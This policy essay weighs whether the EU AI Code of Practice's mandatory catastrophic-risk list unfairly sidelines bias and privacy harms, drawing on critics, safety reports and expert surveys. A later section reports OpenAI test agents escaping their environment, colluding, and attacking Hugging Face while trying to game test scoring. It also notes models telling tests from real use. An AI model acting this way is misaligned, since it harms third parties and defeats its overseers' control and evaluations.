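Child-protection groups were warning about AI-generated abuse images by 2023, two years before people used Grok to make them on X. Critics see this as typical of a Code that lets each company judge whether to assess harms people already suffer, but requires it to assess four dangers that lie mostly in the future. Whether that is a bias depends on how one weighs a likely harm against a severe one, and on how good the evidence is for each.

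### The charge

In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe accused the drafters of favouring "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven risks to fundamental rights, and called that order of priorities "backwards". It made this complaint before the dispute over the third draft, when discrimination was still on the mandatory list.

CDT Europe's argument starts from the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It thought the drafters had looked mainly at severity. For cyber-attacks and CBRN weapons, it asked how much a model adds to the help an attacker can already get from other technology (the marginal risk). It cited a 2024 review by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that found little evidence that the most advanced models add much. It considered "loss of control" too vague for anyone to say how likely it was.

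The rest of the argument is that providers will spend their time on the risks that the Code names, and that small companies and open-source projects have little time to spare. On this view, work on speculative dangers takes time away from known ones.

CDT Europe contrasted these risks with published research on dialect prejudice, racial errors in medical answers, and race and gender bias when GPT models assess job applicants. It asked the drafters to add privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery to the list, and to rank the risks from least to most speculative. It also wanted them to drop "large-scale" from the item on discrimination, because a provider could otherwise neglect bias against small minorities.

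In December 2024 Hugging Face pointed to a different omission in the first draft. It expected most of the harm to come from companies that deploy immature AI everywhere without meaning to hurt anyone. For example, AI-written code could fail and cause an outage like the one in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide. A public office could also rely on a model to summarise people's histories and decide who gets unemployment benefits. None of the draft's six mandatory risks clearly covered such cases.

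Hugging Face also thought the Code's list of risks followed the interests of the largest developers, whose own safety policies covered the same topics. It wanted independent researchers to define the risks, with developers supplying information.

After the third draft appeared, Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a concrete, measurable risk, but said the other three mandatory risks set open-source developers "an impossible challenge". Researchers had not agreed on how to test for them, so a developer could not prove that it had tested enough. Hugging Face expected large companies to produce results loosely related to each topic, while small companies that depend on shared, published methods would have none available. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It wanted the drafters to at least move the three risks to the optional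 list until the next review.

CDT Europe and Hugging Face agreed that evidence should decide the priorities, but CDT Europe wanted more risks on the list and Hugging Face wanted fewer. Hugging Face was also unsure that anyone could measure discrimination in a model outside a particular use, so its objection would not have put bias back on the list.

### The reply

The drafters answer this question with the criteria in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which give weight to speed, irreversibility and disproportionate harm. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, for example, whereas a provider that discovers bias in its CV-screening model can retrain it within weeks.

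Other laws also cover discrimination more fully than help with making weapons. None of the laws that the drafters named would normally require a developer to check whether its model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen. Criminal law punishes the attacker after the attack, when thousands of people may already be dead.

Ranking risks by the evidence for them is also a problem, because rare disasters leave no record until the first one happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those who wait may be unprepared or too late. The final Code leans towards acting early, because its precautionary principle applies particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

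Neither side can settle the matter with numbers. Suppose a duty to test for weapons risks lowers the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average; if by 1 in 100,000, it saves 10. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Now suppose a duty to test for bias halves the wrongful rejections in the earlier hiring example, from 30,000 to 15,000. That benefit is much more certain, but people would still disagree about how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

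The reply is weaker for child abuse material and intimate images. Users of Grok produced them in huge numbers within weeks, a small group can do great harm with them, and victims can rarely get every copy removed. These images therefore meet the drafters' criteria of speed, irreversibility and disproportionate harm about as well as some of the mandatory risks do. Unlike those risks, however, they can also come from models well behind the frontier. Severity and speed therefore don't explain the whole list, and for these images the drafters' case depends on the words "specific to" in the Act's definition.

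### Manipulation is on both sides of the line

The charge also does not fit harmful manipulation, which is one of the four listed risks but not a distant catastrophe. The final Code's definition would cover a party using a model to mislead minority voters about an election.

The evidence that AI can be used to manipulate people has grown quickly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found limited evidence on how common or effective AI-driven efforts to sway public opinion were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It described real-world manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

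In June 2026 a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported experiments in which AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Raising money for charity is not manipulation, and willing study participants are easier to reach than distracted voters. But at least as far as the models' abilities are concerned, the results answer Hugging Face's March 2025 objection that nobody had shown a strong link between better models and this harm.

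Hugging Face also objected that the drafters had left companies to decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean. The final text is more specific, but a provider still has to judge when persuasion becomes "strategic distortion", and a company that earns money when people spend longer with its chatbot has a reason to be lenient with itself.

### What the two International AI Safety Reports conclude

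Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions of the safety report, but they treat the two kinds of harm very differently.

| Harm | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Already well established, with new evidence of subtler forms | Outside the scope |
| Privacy violations | Already well established | Outside the scope |
| Fake sexual images and scams | Already well established, but few reliable statistics | Well documented, with limited data on how common they are |
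| Manipulation | Limited evidence of how common or effective it is | As effective as human-written content in experiments |
| Cyber-attacks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software; criminals and state-linked groups use AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | One company raised the risk rating of its best model from "low" to "medium" | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
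| Loss of control | Hypothetical, as current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Current systems still lack the capabilities, but it is more common for models to tell tests from real use |

The 2025 edition supports the critics on the evidence. Its section on bias describes harm to people on grounds such as race, gender, age and disability, including unequal distribution of resources. Developers can reduce the well-established harms, but no combination of techniques fully eliminates them. By contrast, expert opinion on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely within several years.

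In its response to the third draft, CDT also argued that this edition of the report "explicitly recognises" harms to privacy and the environment "as systemic risks". That conclusion does not hold, because the report uses the term for risks from the widespread use of AI, "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models", whereas the Act requires a link to capabilities. Privacy therefore appears under "systemic risks" in the report for much the same reason that the drafters left it off the mandatory list. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2026 edition that the AI Act uses the term differently.

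The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues state that it is narrower than the previous edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They explain that scientific review is most useful where the least is understood, and that a United Nations scientific panel and others can cover the broader concerns.

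The Code's drafters used similar reasoning when they left discrimination to other laws, and some of them also had roles in the 2026 edition. Marietje Schaake was a senior adviser, Daniel Privitera advised Bengio while his team planned it, and Markus Anderljung reviewed it informally. But several critics of the Code also reviewed the edition, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Hugging Face and David Evan Harris. Bengio wrote that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation.

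The reasoning suits a scientific review better than a regulation. Researchers can reasonably focus on what they understand least, but for a regulator, good evidence of a harm is reason to require companies to reduce it. The 2026 edition also cannot show whether bias and privacy problems got better or worse after January 2025, because its writers did not examine them.

### The evidence on bias and privacy

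The critics' most important study is *Dialect Prejudice Predicts AI Decisions About People's Character, Employability, and Criminality*, which CDT cited on dialect prejudice and model size. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues released it in March 2024, before OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models that the Code's chairs gave as examples of the frontier in July 2025. Hacker and colleagues review more recent work on implicit bias, which has similar findings. Bias is harder for a company to notice, and probably more harmful in recruitment, when a model scores a group's members lower without ever insulting the group.

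On privacy, CDT Europe cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on memorisation, in which a model stores passages from its training data and can repeat them word for word. According to CDT Europe's summary, memorisation grows significantly with a model's capacity, which challenges the assumption that weaker models are just as likely to leak personal data. But capacity refers to size, and a small model can be more capable than an older, larger one. Developers can also remove repeated or personal data before training. A provider would have to test its own model to know whether its frontier abilities had made leaks worse.

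These studies show that bias and memorisation are real and can increase with scale, but not how large either problem is in the models that providers sell in Europe today. Providers are best placed to measure this because they control the models and their training data, but the Code does not require them to do so before they rule the risk out. It does require rigorous tests on cyber-attacks for every new model with systemic risk, so knowledge of that danger will keep growing. Knowledge of discrimination will depend more on outside researchers with less access, and the resulting gap in evidence could later look like a reason to keep the mandatory list short.

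### What the events of 2026 showed

The risks of cyber-attacks and loss of control became much less theoretical in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had compared loss of control to science fiction sixteen months earlier. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

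METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They were not trying to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

This counts as loss of control under a broad definition but not a strict one. The Code's definition covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For at least a week OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so it could hardly have directed them reliably. The safety reports use the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes this case because OpenAI regained control.

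OpenAI's own ratings rose quickly too. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability at launch for the first time, as a precaution. In September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at "Critical", the top level of its scale. OpenAI set the scale and rated its own models, and the ratings describe what a model could do, not harm that has occurred. But a developer has commercial reasons not to call its flagship product dangerous, so the claim deserves some weight.

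These events support the drafters' decision to list cyber offence and loss of control in 2025, when many people thought at least one of them was fanciful. They also support the argument for precaution, since a rule that took effect only after a serious incident would have come too late for this one. They provide much less evidence about CBRN weapons. In 2025 Hugging Face relied on a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models then available. That finding looks much weaker now that many developers have added safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues still found it hard to tell how much the need for materials and equipment limits attackers.

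The events of July do not affect whether the drafters should have left discrimination off the list, because a dangerous hacking model does not make a biased hiring model less harmful. They even weaken one argument for the short list, since a mandatory item has the most effect where companies would otherwise do nothing. OpenAI tested for cyber risks and rated them under its own policy, while the joint letter of March 2025 found that company frameworks mostly ignored human rights.

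This argument is weaker for the other mandatory risks, because companies had been selective about those too. When the final Code came out, Anthropic's framework did not cover manipulation and Meta's did not cover loss of control, as Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers. Hugging Face's complaint that the list copied the largest developers is therefore only partly right, because the topics came from their policies but no single company had committed to all of them.

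The July incident exposed a different limit of the Code. Papadatos noted that the Code does not apply to models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, which he considers a major source of loss-of-control risk. It does require signatories to assess a model during development if they intend to sell it. Whether the Code covers a runaway test therefore depends partly on what the company plans to do with the model, even though loss of control is on the mandatory list of risks.

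### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of harm. In late 2025, before the events at Hugging Face, 272 experts estimated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, first if companies and governments carried on as before, and then if they took pragmatic steps to reduce them. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds.

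The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyber-attacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. Discrimination and loss of privacy were not among the top five.

This broadly supports the Code's choice of weapons, cyber-attacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but not limiting the list to those risks. The Code includes false information and the centralisation of power only as examples for signatories to consider, though deliberate disinformation can count as manipulation. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts thought environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They put all 24 risks above 5%.

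Those percentages look startling partly because the study defines catastrophe broadly. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A long outage caused by faulty AI-written code might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Harms that Hugging Face considered ordinary and neglected could therefore count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues caution that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

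Two of the Code's vice-chairs were also involved in the study, Marta Ziosi as a co-author and Anka Reuel as an expert. Two people can hardly have shifted the average of 272, but a panel of AI specialists may see some dangers more clearly than others. The experts judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for reducing them.

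### Do the two priorities compete?

People who object to talk of AI catastrophes often say that it distracts from present harms. In the version of this argument presented in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), warnings about human extinction draw attention away from current harms because they increase hype and investment in AI and give technology executives a prominent role in the debate.

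Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and may have caused the warnings too. Companies also often talk about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands. The argument is stronger where executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead, since this could well distract from current problems.

Experimental evidence counts against the simplest version of the claim that attention to catastrophic risks distracts people from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both claims can be true, because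 an institution with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to prioritise even if readers worry about both.

Companies face a less difficult choice between catastrophic risks and observed harms than CDT Europe and Hugging Face suggested. To test each risk under the Code, a signatory needs a team with technical skills and knowledge of the subject, enough computing power, adequate time and usually outside evaluators. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Adding discrimination to the four risks would mean roughly another month of testing, which could run alongside the rest, plus the other duties that come with each risk. Testing for weapons and testing for bias would seldom compete for staff, because the first needs biologists and the second needs specialists in equality law and recruitment.

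A company such as Google or OpenAI could easily afford this. The burden would be much heavier for a small team that builds a frontier model from open components, and Hugging Face doubted the chairs' estimate that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. The final Code allows simplified compliance for smaller firms and encourages companies to share test methods. Sharing would help with bias in particular, since outside researchers already publish many bias tests.

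The Code could have put both kinds of harm on one list, as its second draft did, and some organisations that work on catastrophic risk later asked for such a list. The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health authorities, a government would find it harder to contain an engineered virus.

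How companies read the final list matters as much as what it permits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes fundamental rights in its summary of the risks providers must look for, whereas METR's updated template is for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks".

Competition for attention between risks is probably greatest inside the AI Office. In July 2025 the chairs wrote that its staff were excellent but few, and "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines". An official with limited time will look first at the risks that every signatory has to assess, and will always treat an escaped agent as more urgent than a model that gives lower marks to writing in a dialect.
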